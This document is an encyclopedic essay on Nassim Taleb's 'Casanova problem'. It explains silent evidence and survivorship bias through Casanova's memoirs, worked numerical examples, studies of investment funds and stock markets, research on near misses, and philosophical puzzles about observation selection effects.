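# Taleb's Casanova problem: silent evidence, survivorship bias and the lucky star

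## Taleb's story of Casanova and the idea of silent evidence

The Casanova problem concerns learning from one's own experience. A person who has escaped many dangers can conclude that he is the sort of person who escapes. Other people faced the same dangers and did not escape, but they seldom left accounts to compare with his. The problem is named after Giacomo Casanova (1725–1798), the Venetian adventurer, seducer and memoirist. The same reasoning applies to investors, companies and cities, and philosophers dispute whether it applies to the human species.

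The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the idea its best-known form in *The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007), a book about rare events with large consequences that people fail to foresee but explain afterwards. Its eighth chapter, "Giacomo Casanova's Unfailing Luck", deals with the people and things that drop out of history before anyone can count them. Taleb calls these missing cases "silent evidence" and speaks of the "Casanova bias". The name "Casanova problem" is mostly a later shorthand, though Taleb uses it in an endnote about philosophers who worked alone and whose writings were therefore less likely to last.

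In Taleb's telling, Casanova suffered one setback after another and recovered each time because he met someone with a financial proposal, a new patron, or an old patron who had forgotten Casanova's betrayal. Casanova credited his lucky star, his *étoile*, and came to see the ability to recover as a trait of his own. Taleb asks the reader to consider all the colourful adventurers who have ever lived. Misfortune crushed many of them, but among so many, a few were bound to recover repeatedly. Those few will tend to think themselves indestructible, and their lives will have been long and interesting enough to fill a book. The adventurers who write memoirs are therefore largely the lucky ones, and a reader who knows only their memoirs will think such luck is more common than it is.

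Taleb adds a smaller example about the fiancé of a woman he knew. The man, a civil servant's son, had made money in a few deals and was spending it on handmade shoes, Cuban cigars and collectible cars. He was going through a bad patch, but she told Taleb not to worry, because he always came back with a vengeance. Some years later, while writing the chapter, Taleb looked him up. He had not recovered, and he no longer mixed with the other big spenders, so a newcomer to that group was unlikely to meet him and learn from what had happened.

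### What Casanova wrote about his luck

Taleb quotes no passage to support the *étoile*, or lucky star, and his endnote on Casanova refers only to a 1969 book by Masters. Casanova's own explanations of his good fortune go beyond a star. In the preface to his life story he credits God. In the 1894 English translation, *The Memoirs of Jacques Casanova de Seingalt*, he calls the Stoic doctrine of Destiny "a bubble engendered by the imagination of man" and declares himself a free agent. He writes that he has prayed in his distress and that God "has always granted my prayers". He adds that one must believe a prayer has been answered even when it appears to have failed, so no outcome could count against the belief.

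The English wording should be read with some caution because Jean Laforgue, who taught French in Dresden, rewrote the memoirs for their first French edition. The critic Arthur Symons compared passages with the manuscript and found hardly three consecutive sentences that Laforgue had left unchanged. But the religious strain is Casanova's own. Lambert, in *Casanova, la passion de la liberté*, a dossier for the French national library, notes that Casanova took the Stoic motto *Sequere Deum*, "follow God", for his life and saw its course as proof of his good fortune.

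Elsewhere in the memoirs he gives the credit to himself. In a passage on astrology, he writes that we ourselves create our "soi-disant destin", our so-called destiny. He also drew a general law from his most famous exploit, his escape from the Leads, the cells under the roof of the Doge's palace. The Venetian authorities locked him up there in July 1755. He dug at the floor until his jailers discovered the hole, then started on the ceiling, and on the night of 31 October 1756 he got out over the roof and through the palace. In a passage that Lambert quotes, he concluded that a man who sets his mind on a project and thinks of nothing else must succeed, whatever the difficulties. Such a man, he wrote, will become grand vizier or pope, or bring down a monarchy, provided he starts early enough.

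That sentence serves Taleb's purpose better than the star does. Plenty of prisoners must have thought of nothing but escape, but Lambert describes Casanova's escape as the only one from that prison. The story then gained him entry to drawing rooms across Europe. Prisoners who were just as determined but never got out had no such story to tell.

Casanova was in one respect a better witness than the parable suggests, because he noticed that outcomes do not always match merit. He writes in the preface that he had often met with happiness after an imprudent step "which ought to have brought ruin upon me", and that dire misfortune had followed some of his most cautious decisions. In an inn at Zurich, after a narrow escape, he concluded that his reverses had all been his own fault and that he had nearly always trifled with fortune when it favoured him. For the most part, however, he attributed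 his repeated recoveries to something about himself or to God's care for him, so Taleb's objection still applies.

His luck did not quite last. After nearly two decades of exile he returned to Venice in 1774, worked as an informer for the same Inquisitors who had jailed him, and had to leave again within ten years, this time for good. From 1785 he was Count Waldstein's librarian at Dux in Bohemia, where he wrote his memoirs and died on 4 June 1798. A sketch of his old age in the thirtieth volume of the English *Memoirs* describes him entering rooms with the stately bow of his youth, wearing paste stones in place of his diamonds, while everyone laughs. He still had a post, a roof and some 25,000 books, but nobody came to restore his fortunes. The title of his manuscript says it covers his life up to 1797, but the text breaks off in 1774. Anyone who knows Casanova only from his memoirs therefore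 reads about his recoveries but not about the later years, when they stopped.

### Silent evidence and survivorship bias

Taleb's oldest example comes from Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods* (45 BC). A friend showed Diagoras, a notorious unbeliever, the painted tablets that sailors had hung in a temple after praying and surviving a storm, as proof that the gods took care of men. Diagoras answered that nobody had painted the ones who were shipwrecked and drowned. Taleb has him ask where the pictures are of those who prayed and then drowned. This is closer to Francis Bacon's retelling in the *Novum Organum* (1620), and it is sharper because it identifies exactly the group one would have to count. If praying sailors drown as often as the rest, the tablets are no evidence that prayer works, however many there are. Casanova's remark that God had always granted his prayers is the same kind of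 evidence as the tablets.

Cicero gives Diagoras a second retort that Taleb leaves out. Diagoras was at sea in a storm, and the crew muttered that they had brought it on themselves by taking an atheist aboard. He pointed to other ships struggling on the same course and asked whether they had a Diagoras on board too. The crew could settle the matter by looking at these comparison cases, whereas the sailors in front of the tablets had none in view.

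Silent evidence consists of the cases missing from a record because the process under study removed them or kept anyone from reporting them. In the book's glossary, Taleb defines the fallacy of silent evidence more loosely, saying that when we look at history, we see "only the rosier parts of the process". Survivorship bias is the statisticians' term for treating those who passed a selection as typical of everyone who entered it, and Taleb's endnotes equate it with silent evidence. He defines bias as a systematic difference between what one sees and what is there, like a scale that always adds a few pounds. Such an error can in principle be measured and corrected by including the missing cases in the count.

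Taleb's endnotes equate silent evidence with survivorship bias, but this is too simple, because several of his cases involve no survivors in the ordinary sense. For example, newspapers report on criminals whom the police have caught and miss the successful ones, so a reader who relies on the news may think criminals less intelligent, and crime less rewarding, than they are. Silent evidence is anything left out by the way we look, including successes. Survivorship bias is the common special case in which cases are missing because they failed.

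Lost books show how the two overlap. Historians used to describe the Phoenicians, who are supposed to have invented the alphabet, as a merchant people without a literature, because none has survived. Taleb replies that they seem to have written a good deal, but on a perishable kind of papyrus. Ancient works that nobody copied before scribes switched to parchment, in the second or third century, disappeared. Rot and copyists' choices determined which works survived, and neither has much to do with whether a people cared about literature.

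Taleb then turns to literary fame. Critics credit Balzac's standing to his realism, insight and treatment of character. Taleb argues that these qualities explain it only if forgotten novelists lacked them. If dozens of comparable manuscripts perished, Balzac was luckier than his peers and "less uniquely talented than we think", which does not mean he was untalented. To suggest the size of the missing group, Taleb says that *The New Yorker* rejects close to a hundred manuscripts a day and that respectable French publishers accept one in ten thousand first novels and similar works. He finds the same point in Balzac's own *Lost Illusions*, where one publisher rejects young Lucien's manuscript without reading it and another accepts it, also unread, once Lucien has a reputation.

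The argument's weak point is its condition that many of the lost novels were as good as Balzac's. Rejection figures show that many manuscripts were turned down, but not how good they were. Nobody can read the lost novels, so readers cannot be sure whether Balzac was ordinary or unique. Taleb claims only this uncertainty when he is being careful.

The third group of cases comes from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, whose essay on what we see and what we do not see concerns the unseen harms of policy. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, legislators promised on television to rebuild. Taleb writes that the money had to be taken from something else, perhaps cancer research, and that the patients who died for want of it would not be shown on television. Similarly, it is easy to interview workers who keep their posts because of job-protection laws, but hard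 to interview the people whom firms never hired because those laws made hiring riskier. Taleb's most concrete example is the attack of 11 September 2001. Many Americans afterwards drove instead of flying. Driving is far more dangerous, and by the estimate he reports, close to a thousand extra people died on the roads in the last three months of that year. Their families received no support and did not know that the deaths were connected to the attack.

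These cases stretch the idea of silent evidence well beyond the drowned sailors, whom a diligent clerk could have listed by name. The extra road deaths of 2001 appear in the statistics as a surplus, but no clerk could say which drivers would otherwise have lived. The patients whom a research budget might have saved are even harder to identify, since one has to estimate what the money would have bought. A fuller count would recover the missing sailors, but Bastiat's kind of silent evidence requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. Honest people can disagree about that even with complete records, and a politician's opponents can always invent unseen victims.

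### The illusion of stability

Taleb uses Casanova to illustrate what he considers the gravest form of silent evidence, the illusion of stability. Someone who has survived a serious threat will underestimate how serious it was. This does more harm than a mistaken view of Balzac, because the survivor misjudges his own exposure to danger and is likely to go on as before. Each escape makes him more comfortable with the mistake, because it looks like further confirmation. Taleb says the bias makes the survivor "an unqualified witness of the process".

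He extends this to cities, using a *New York Times* article about a 77-year-old economist who had followed New York's ups and downs for about fifty years. The economist told the paper that the city had "a record of going through tough times" and coming back stronger. Taleb proposes to treat cities as little Casanovas and run a group of them through a simulator of history, which some will survive: Rome, Athens, Carthage, Byzantium, Tyre, Jericho, Peoria and New York. He is sure that Carthage, Tyre and Jericho had their own eloquent economists, who said that enemies had tried many times to destroy their city and that it was now invincible.

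Carthage suits the argument well because it recovered its prosperity after losing two long wars against Rome, and then the Romans destroyed it in 146 BC. A Carthaginian in 150 BC could have made the New York economist's argument with a stronger record of recovery. Tyre and Jericho are odder choices, since people live in both today. Taleb also doesn't count how many cities have recovered from disaster and how many have not, and without that count his simulator shows only that a good record is compatible with luck. New York may well have a harbour, an industry or a form of government that helps it recover, but the economist was wrong to treat its past recoveries as sufficient proof of such an advantage. Taleb invites readers to put others in the economist's place, such as a chief executive, a general with a record of success, or the people who praised the financial system's resilience in 2007,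 the year before the banking crisis.

### What Taleb advises

Taleb concludes that having arrived somewhere by accident is no reason to "continue to take the same risks". He is responding to an argument he had often heard, that optimism and daring must be good for people because daring ancestors brought them this far. He compares this reasoning to that of a man who survives Russian roulette, pockets the money and recommends the game. Taleb thinks people who came through by luck should enjoy what they have and become more cautious to keep it.

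Taleb thinks that opening a restaurant in Manhattan is foolish, and that the packed dining rooms of Midtown mislead people into trying it because the failed restaurants have gone. Yet he also says that economic growth comes from this kind of risk-taking. Both can be true because the losses and the gains fall on different people. The owner goes bankrupt when a restaurant fails, while the city keeps the good ones. No one else benefits in this way from Russian roulette, or from a gamble in which everyone shares the same loss. Taleb's advice is therefore strongest where a single failure would be ruinous, and much weaker for a society that can survive many small failures.

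Taleb objects to "the encouragement of uninformed risk taking", not to risk taking itself, which he had done for a living. He cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for evidence that people usually take risks because they are unaware of the odds, not because they are brave. An adventurer who knew how most adventurers end up and went ahead anyway would not be making Casanova's mistake.

Taleb also qualifies his claim about causes. He argues that survivorship weakens explanations that use the word "because", and that the word should be kept, as far as possible, for conclusions drawn from experiments. But he writes that he is not denying that causes exist, and he warns readers not to use the argument as an excuse for learning nothing from history. Casanova may have had something that the ruined adventurers lacked, such as charm, nerve or a talent for picking patrons. His memoirs cannot settle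 the question, because the men we would need to compare him with did not write theirs.

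## How counting only survivors distorts the odds

To see what the memoirs that ruined adventurers never wrote would have changed, we can invent a group of adventurers. Taleb does this by computer, generating histories that contain millions of artificial Casanovas. He knows their properties because he set them, so he can compare them with what an observer of the winners would report. A smaller version can be worked out by hand.

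### Ten dangers and ten memoirs

Suppose 10,240 adventurers set out, all equal in courage, charm and judgment. They face ten dangers in turn, and each danger has a one-half chance of ruining an adventurer, no matter how many he has already survived. About 5,120 get past the first danger and 2,560 past the second. The number keeps halving until about ten are left after the tenth, and those ten write memoirs.

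At the start, any particular adventurer had a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping ten times in a row (a half multiplied by itself ten times), but somebody was almost certain to do it, since the chance that nobody would was only about 1 in 22,000. Taleb's reference point argument is that we should therefore compute the odds from everyone who started, not from the winner's position. His example is a gambler who wins at roulette seven times running and thinks the odds, which Taleb puts at one in several million, are too long for luck. But people have played several million sessions of roulette, so somebody was bound to have such a streak.

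The argument works only if the cohort is large enough. If only 100 adventurers had set out, the chance that at least one survived would have been about 9 per cent, and a man with ten escapes would need some explanation. Taleb says only that there are plenty of adventurers, and doesn't estimate how many men ran Casanova's risks or how long the odds against him were.

The ten memoirists are no safer than they were at the start. An eleventh danger would again have a one-half chance of ruining each of them, so it would ruin about five. Roughly ten other men escaped nine dangers before the tenth ruined them, and a year earlier they could have written much the same book.

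Suppose a reader has only the ten memoirs, which describe 100 dangers and 100 escapes. If he treats those as a fair sample, the usual statistical formula lets him say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 in 100 such dangers end in ruin. Even if every line of the memoirs is true, his estimate is far too low, because the whole cohort met about 20,460 dangers and half of them, about 10,230, ended in ruin.

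He may also conclude that the memoirists had some quality that saved them, or that their ordeals toughened them. Both conclusions are false here, because the adventurers were identical and learned nothing from the dangers.

Counting only survivors can make a risk look smaller than it is even when the others have quit rather than died. Gamblers say that beginners are lucky, and Taleb reports that researchers have confirmed it. His explanation is that people who lose at the start give up, while those who win carry on. Most gamblers in a casino will therefore truthfully remember winning when they began.

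### Traits that the failures shared

Studies of millionaires often list the traits that successful people share, usually courage, optimism and a willingness to take risks, and present them as a recipe for success. Taleb objects that the people who failed had the same traits. The people who failed are hard to study because publishers have little interest in their stories. The best honest book on finance he knows, *What I Learned Losing a Million Dollars*, had to be self-published.

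Suppose that 80 per cent of the invented adventurers wore a lucky ring, which had no effect. About eight of the ten memoirists would have worn one, and a reader looking for their secret would notice it. But about 8,184 of the 10,230 who were ruined would have worn one too. To learn whether the ring helps, the reader has to compare the share of ring-wearers in the two groups, and the memoirs cover only the survivors.

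Taleb goes further and says that millionaires differ from the failures mostly by luck. He supports this with a thought experiment rather than a count of real cases. Even if everyone who went bankrupt was brave, courage might still be necessary for getting rich, or might improve a person's chances. Leaving out the failures makes the millionaire studies worthless as evidence that courage helps, but it doesn't show that courage is useless.

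The organisational researcher Jerker Denrell described a subtler form of the mistake in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). He argued that a risky practice unrelated to performance among all firms can seem to improve performance among the firms that survive. Imagine 1,000 cautious firms that each earn 5 per cent, and 1,000 bold ones, of which half earn 15 per cent and half lose 5 per cent. Both groups earn 5 per cent on average. If the loss-makers close, the remaining bold firms all earn 15 per cent, three times as much as the cautious ones. An observer who compares the surviving bold firms with the cautious ones will conclude that boldness pays, however many survivors he includes.

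Denrell argues that, by the same reasoning, unreliable and poorly informed practices can look better than reliable and well-informed ones, and staking everything on one product can look better than spreading the money around. His theoretical argument shows that missing failures can produce these beliefs, but not how much standard management advice is wrong as a result.

Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to Krakovsky's (2004) article for Stanford's business school. The speaker praised the founders for persisting after setbacks and winning over sceptics. Denrell thought that a person would also need those qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad project costs most when its founder refuses to give up and keeps finding new backers. He also doubts that better records would be enough, because people who know just as much about a failed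 firm as about a successful one still tend to call the same decision reckless in the failed firm and visionary in the successful one.

### The irradiated rats

Taleb's third case comes from a newspaper article that attributed the toughness of Russian Mafia members in New York to their years in the Gulag, the Soviet labour camps. Many prisoners died in the camps, and those who came out may have been tough before they went in. Taleb himself found the article's explanation reasonable at first.

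Taleb illustrates the mistake by imagining an experiment in which thousands of rats of every kind, collected from the kitchens of New York restaurants, are exposed to rising levels of radiation. The radiation weakens every rat, and at each level the weaker ones die. The survivors are still stronger than the average New York rat, so someone who sees only them might conclude that the radiation made them stronger.

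Suppose ten rats have strengths of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, for an average of 55. A dose of radiation takes 10 points from each and kills any rat left with less than 40. The six survivors have strengths from 40 to 90 and an average of 65, which is 10 points higher than the original average even though the radiation weakened every rat.

Taleb once made a harmless version of this mistake. He admired swimmers' long muscles and decided to spend time in the university pool to develop the same build. He later realised that people born with that build make better swimmers, so they are the people one sees at the pool.

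He calls the bias "vicious" because it is hardest to see where it does the most harm. The deadlier the treatment, the fewer victims remain to be seen. If each danger ruined only one adventurer in ten, about 3,570 of the 10,240 would come through all ten dangers, compared with about ten when the risk is one half. In both cases, every survivor's memoir would describe ten dangers and ten escapes. A reader who judged the risk from the memoirs would put it at zero, so the error would be as large as the actual risk. This applies only to someone who has nothing but the memoirs. Someone with a list of everyone who set out would find the deadliest risks the easiest to spot.

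Taleb also says that the more injurious the treatment, the larger the gap between the surviving rats and the rest, but this claim is less secure. If the dose takes 30 points instead of 10 from each of the ten rats, and still kills those left with less than 40, four survive with an average of 55, the same as the group's average at the start. The survivors no longer look stronger than the original group, because the harm done to them now shows in their average. A harsher treatment misleads the observer more only if it kills many more rats without doing much more damage to the survivors.

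He says the illusion requires differences in strength among the rats, uneven treatment, or both. Without either, the rats would all live or all die. But the survivors can look stronger than ordinary rats only if some were stronger to begin with. If the rats were identical and a few got a light dose, those few would survive but be somewhat weaker than untreated rats. Even when strength varies, more selection doesn't always leave better survivors. In a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of those who remain can rise at first and later fall.

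### Investment funds

Finance is a good place to measure the effect, because funds and stock exchanges leave price records even when they fail. Taleb himself again uses a simulation, in which he gives investors purely random results and fires the losers every year. After some time, a few remain who have never had a bad year. Clients who see only those few will credit them with skill.

Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, asked whether survivorship bias could explain reports that a fund's past results predict its future ones. They studied how volatility and returns are related once failed funds have dropped out of a sample. Suppose that 100 calm funds return nothing each year, while 100 volatile funds gain or lose 10 per cent with equal chance, and that any fund with a losing year closes. After two years the database holds the 100 calm funds and about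 25 volatile ones, all of which gained 10 per cent both times. Every fund in the database that won in the first year also won in the second, although no manager has any skill, because the roughly 25 funds that won and then lost have closed. Brown and colleagues used their own numerical examples to show that the effect could be strong enough to account for the published evidence.

That meant skill wasn't needed to explain the published results, but it didn't show that they were spurious. Carhart and colleagues (2002) examined actual funds in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* and found that looking only at survivors weakened the evidence that good performance persists. The difference arises because funds in their data seem to close after several poor years, not after one. A fund that did badly early on therefore stays in the sample only if it later recovered, which hides some of the persistence.

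They also measured how much the missing funds inflate average returns. The bias was 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples and grew to 1 point a year in samples longer than 15 years. A longer record that includes only survivors is more biased because more funds have had time to fail and drop out, although longer records are normally better evidence.

### Stock markets

Whole stock markets can fail too. Estimates of long-run share returns have usually relied on American data, and the United States had an unusually fortunate twentieth century. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share-price indexes for 39 markets, some going back to the 1920s. From 1921 to 1996, American shares rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation, more than in any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8 per cent.

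Most of the markets behind that median still exist, so the gap does not measure the effect of dead ones. An earlier version of the study, NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), came closer. It reports that a world index that counted each market only since its last interruption returned 5.35 per cent a year. Adding the earlier years of markets that had closed and reopened lowered the return to 4.86 per cent. Adding the markets that never reopened, on the assumption that they lost half their value, lowered it to 4.74 per cent. The total difference of 0.61 points a year compounds to about 55 per cent more wealth over 75 years. Markets that never reopened account for only 0.12 points of that difference, and the rest comes from leaving out the bad years of markets that recovered.

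Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2006), in *The Worldwide Equity Premium*, reached almost the same figure for dead markets by a different method, and concluded that the survivorship effect is negligible. Their data ran from 1900 to 2005 and covered 17 countries, which together held an estimated 90 per cent of the world's share value at the start. They assumed the worst, that the missing tenth became worthless. An investor who owned the whole world's shares would then have ended with 0.9 times the wealth calculated from the surviving markets alone. Over 106 years, that is a yearly factor of 0.9 to the power 1/106, or about 0.999, so the surviving markets overstate returns by at most a tenth of a percentage point a year. Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, had already argued on theoretical grounds that a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance of market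 failure.

Dimson and colleagues also criticised Jorion and Goetzmann's data for lacking dividends, which make up much of what shareholders earn. Outside the United States and Britain, the data included pre-1970 dividends for only four markets. With dividends included, shares in Sweden, Australia and South Africa did better than American ones from 1900 to 2005.

Dimson and colleagues take more seriously the "success bias" that comes from choosing a case because it did well. Their clearest example is a British share index that two banks used for the years from 1919 to 1935. Its compilers had picked 30 large companies of 1935 and traced them backwards, which no investor in 1919 could have done. Correcting the index cut the average yearly gain of shares over safe government bills in that period from 10.6 to 5.2 per cent. Some of the companies missing from the old index had failed, but others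 had merely done less well.

The small figure for dead markets is an average for someone who owned shares in every market. An investor with all his money in Russian shares in 1917 lost everything, as did one with all his money in Chinese shares in 1949, and neither had gains in New York to offset the loss. An adventurer is in the same position because he has only one life and cannot spread his risk across the cohort.

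### How people judge a narrow escape

Taleb uses "illusion of stability" to describe how survivors underrate the dangers they escaped. His chapter cites no experiment for this psychological claim. The closest thing to a test is research on near misses, events in which only chance prevented a disaster.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on failures but gave only one a paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. The near misses seem to have made people feel safer without necessarily lowering the probability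 of failure they would have stated. If survivors react the same way, Casanova could have known the odds and still felt they did not apply to him.

The effect also appears outside project management, in research on floods and hurricanes by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

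But a narrow escape can also make people more careful. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, by the security specialist Schneier (2015), quotes later work by the same three researchers. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the next danger and took more risk. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect reversed and they took more precautions. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, says that most people find near misses reassuring and that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings.

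Temperament also affects how people interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal as a Psychological Trait* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of safety or of danger. The scores helped predict how people responded to a hypothetical near-disaster.

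Taleb's claim therefore describes a common tendency, though not a universal one. The experiments also test something slightly different. Taleb is talking about people who look back on nearly losing their own lives, whereas most participants read about a danger and then made a choice about the next one. Someone reading about a space mission was never in danger, and may be easier to reassure than Casanova was just after he climbed off the roof of the Doge's palace.

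## What a survivor can learn from having survived

The invented adventurers in the ten dangers were identical, so any survivor who thought himself special was wrong. Real adventurers differ, and Taleb's reference point argument has to work for them too. The argument does establish that we should expect to find a man with Casanova's record in a large enough cohort, even if nobody has a lucky star.

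But Taleb goes further, writing that "conditional on such survival, one cannot read that much into the process", and that we should invoke randomness instead, by which he means admitting that we don't know. This follows only if luck and real resilience would have made the survival about equally probable, and often they wouldn't have.

Taleb's own life is a counterexample. At eighteen he caught typhoid fever in wartime Lebanon, and he writes that he would not be here without antibiotics, which had been discovered only a few decades earlier. He tells the story to show how unlikely his existence is, but he also names a cause of his survival, and he is surely right about it. His recovery alone could not have taught him this, since some people recover from typhoid without treatment. Doctors know what the drugs do because they have seen patients with and without them.

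### A cohort with unequal members

Suppose that 1 per cent of the 10,240 adventurers are resilient and escape each danger with a chance of 0.9, while the rest have the usual chance of 0.5. A resilient man then has about a 35 per cent chance of escaping ten times, and an ordinary man about 0.1 per cent. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and evidence favours the hypothesis with the higher likelihood. Each escape is 1.8 times as probable for a resilient man, so ten escapes favour resilience by 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357 to 1.

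Resilient men were scarce to begin with, so that does not make the survivor 357 times more likely to be resilient than ordinary. About 102 resilient men and 10,138 ordinary men set out, and about 36 of the resilient men and ten of the ordinary men survive. So about 78 per cent of the survivors are resilient, and their average chance of surviving the next danger is about 0.81. A survivor who wrote in his memoirs that he had a gift for recovery would usually be right, even if he had never thought about the men who were ruined.

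If only 1 in 10,000 is resilient, about one resilient man sets out and he will probably fail along the way, while about ten ordinary men still get through by luck. Resilient men then make up about 3 per cent of the survivors, and the survivors' average chance of surviving the next danger is barely better than a half. Their memoirs would read the same in both cases. Eight escapes are enough to make resilience a more likely explanation than luck when 1 man in 100 is resilient, but it takes sixteen when only 1 in 10,000 is.

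Whether Casanova is wrong therefore depends on how common real resilience is, which he cannot learn from his own life. Charm and a talent for picking patrons are surely more common than 1 in 10,000, but it is less clear how much they help. If they raised a man's chance of surviving each danger only from 0.5 to 0.6, he would be about six times as likely as other men to survive ten dangers. If 1 per cent of men had these gifts, such men would then make up only about 6 per cent of survivors. The calculation also assumes that the gifts last, and Casanova's apparently did not.

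A given survivor is just as likely to be resilient whether 100 men or ten million set out, provided the proportion of resilient men was the same. Taleb is right that we should start from everyone who set out, but to judge one survivor we need to know the mix of people in that group rather than its size.

### The friend, the reader and Casanova

A survivor may also want to know how dangerous the life is for everybody. Suppose the adventurers are all alike again, but nobody knows whether they live in a mild world, where nine in ten survive each danger, or a harsh one, where half do. What we can learn about this from Casanova's ten escapes depends on how we came to hear of them.

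Suppose a friend decided to follow Casanova's career when both were young, before any of the dangers. If Casanova had failed to escape the third danger, the friend would have known. Ten escapes are about 357 times as probable in the mild world as in the harsh one, so the friend has strong evidence that the world is mild.

A reader who discovers Casanova through his memoirs has much less evidence. If 10,240 men set out, both worlds would produce memoirs of ten escapes, and he could tell the worlds apart only by counting the books, about ten in the harsh world and about 3,570 in the mild one. But if he knew that only 100 men had set out, even one book would be informative, because the mild world would be practically certain to produce one and the harsh world would have only a 9 per cent chance.

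In the unequal cohort, a reader who knew how common resilience was and how much it helped could still conclude that a memoirist picked at random was probably resilient. But he cannot work out the ordinary man's risk from the memoirist's adventures.

Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, gives a simple case in which the same information means different things to different people. A full prison has a small block with two cells and a large block with six. A prisoner learns that he is in cell number 2 of his block. Each block has one such cell, so he is equally likely to be in either. In the second version, someone picks at random between an urn holding two numbered balls and an urn holding six, then draws ball number 2. This time the small urn is three times as likely, because the chance of drawing that ball is one in two from the small urn and one in six from the large one. Garisto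 was writing about the "Doomsday argument", an attempt to predict how long humanity will last, not about people who escape danger. Still, his example shows why it matters whether the reader picked Casanova off a shelf or the friend was already following him.

Casanova's own case is harder to classify, because he did not select his life from among many, but some of the dangers he faced could have killed him before he could notice that he had failed. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which evidence can be selective. Sometimes the instrument is limited, as when a fishing net catches only part of what is in the lake. In other cases, the evidence is limited by the conditions needed for an observer to exist at all, which Bostrom calls an observation selection effect.

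Most of Casanova's misfortunes involved no such effect. Bankruptcy, exile and prison leave a man alive to know about them, as Casanova knew about his own decline in Bohemia. Readers never heard from the ruined adventurers, but the adventurers themselves knew what had happened to them. For these dangers Casanova is in the same position as his friend and can count his escapes as evidence, so the dispute is over dangers that would have killed him.

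### The firing squad and the two guns

The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, since his survival would then be far more probable than if all fifty had missed by accident. The prisoner could say instead that there is nothing to explain, because he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him, but Leslie thought this answer clearly inadequate.

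Elliott Sober, another philosopher, objected that the prisoner must take his survival as given, because he could never have observed his own death. If he observes anything, he is certain to observe that he is alive, whatever the marksmen intended. On Sober's view, the prisoner's survival is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses and gives him no evidence about the marksmen's intentions. It gives a bystander strong evidence, because the bystander might have seen him dead. Oddly, this means the two could agree on every fact about the volley and still have to disagree about what it showed.

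Jonathan Weisberg replied that Sober was confused about which information belongs in the background when we compare likelihoods. Before the volley, the prisoner knows that if he observes anything afterward, he will observe that he is alive, but he doesn't know that he will observe anything. If he treats his survival as settled from the start, he discards what he learned by surviving.

Peter van Inwagen's version replaces the marksmen with a bundle of 1,048,576 straws. You must draw one, and unless it is the shortest, you will die before you realise you have lost. You draw the shortest. Van Inwagen thinks the only reasonable conclusion is that somebody rigged the draw. Bostrom (2002), in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, largely agrees, provided rigging was not too improbable beforehand, a condition he takes from Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson. If you had searched the room and could see no way for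 anyone to interfere, luck might remain the better explanation. Likewise, in the unequal cohort, ten escapes were good evidence of resilience, but not enough to outweigh the fact that resilience was very rare.

These examples rely on intuitions that not everyone shares. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) argues the point without them. In the paper's example, you have two guns, one of which fires 1 time in 1,000 and the other 999 times in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive, and then you must play again. If you have learned nothing from surviving about which gun you hold, you should not care whether you keep it or switch. But if you plan to keep your gun, you have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, because you will almost certainly survive if you first picked the safer gun. If you plan to switch, you must survive one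 round with the deadlier gun, so your chance is about 1 in 1,000.

If 2,000 people play, half of them with each gun, about 1,000 survive the first round, and all but one of those survivors hold the safer gun. About 998 survive the second round if they all keep their guns, but only about two do if they all switch.

Jonas Moss, who commented on the essay, at first thought it obvious that the survivor learns nothing. The second round changed his mind, because he saw that his method treated survival as certain when the player was judging the guns but as uncertain when the player was choosing what to do next. He called that incoherent, though he was still uncomfortable pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence. Crisford thought the bet showed only that Moss's original probabilities were a poor guide to decisions, not that they were wrong. That is still a serious defect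 for a survivor who has to decide whether to keep taking risks.

None of this justifies the man in Taleb's comparison who survives Russian roulette and recommends it. He knows how many chambers and bullets the revolver has, so surviving gives him no reason to revise the odds. Crisford's player learns something only because he doesn't know which gun he picked. Casanova is somewhere between them, since he had some idea of the risk of breaking out of the Doge's prison but didn't know the exact odds.

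Another difficulty arises when everyone shares the same danger. Each of Crisford's players can learn about his own gun, but the adventurers in the harsh world are all in effect using the same one. About ten of them will still survive and be tempted to call the world mild. Whether each survivor may reason as the friend did depends on how one should treat the fact of being one observer rather than another. This question matters most when the survivor is a whole species.

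### Many adventurers and many universes

Taleb also applies the argument to the universe. Physicists have found that some features of the universe seem finely tuned for life. In the classical big bang model, for example, a slightly faster early expansion would have left only a thinning gas with no galaxies, and a slightly slower one would soon have ended in collapse. Some people conclude that this cannot be luck. Taleb asks us to think of "all the possible worlds as little Casanovas", each following its own fate. People living in a world that survived feel that something must have guided it, but anyone who could see all the worlds would have expected at least one to survive.

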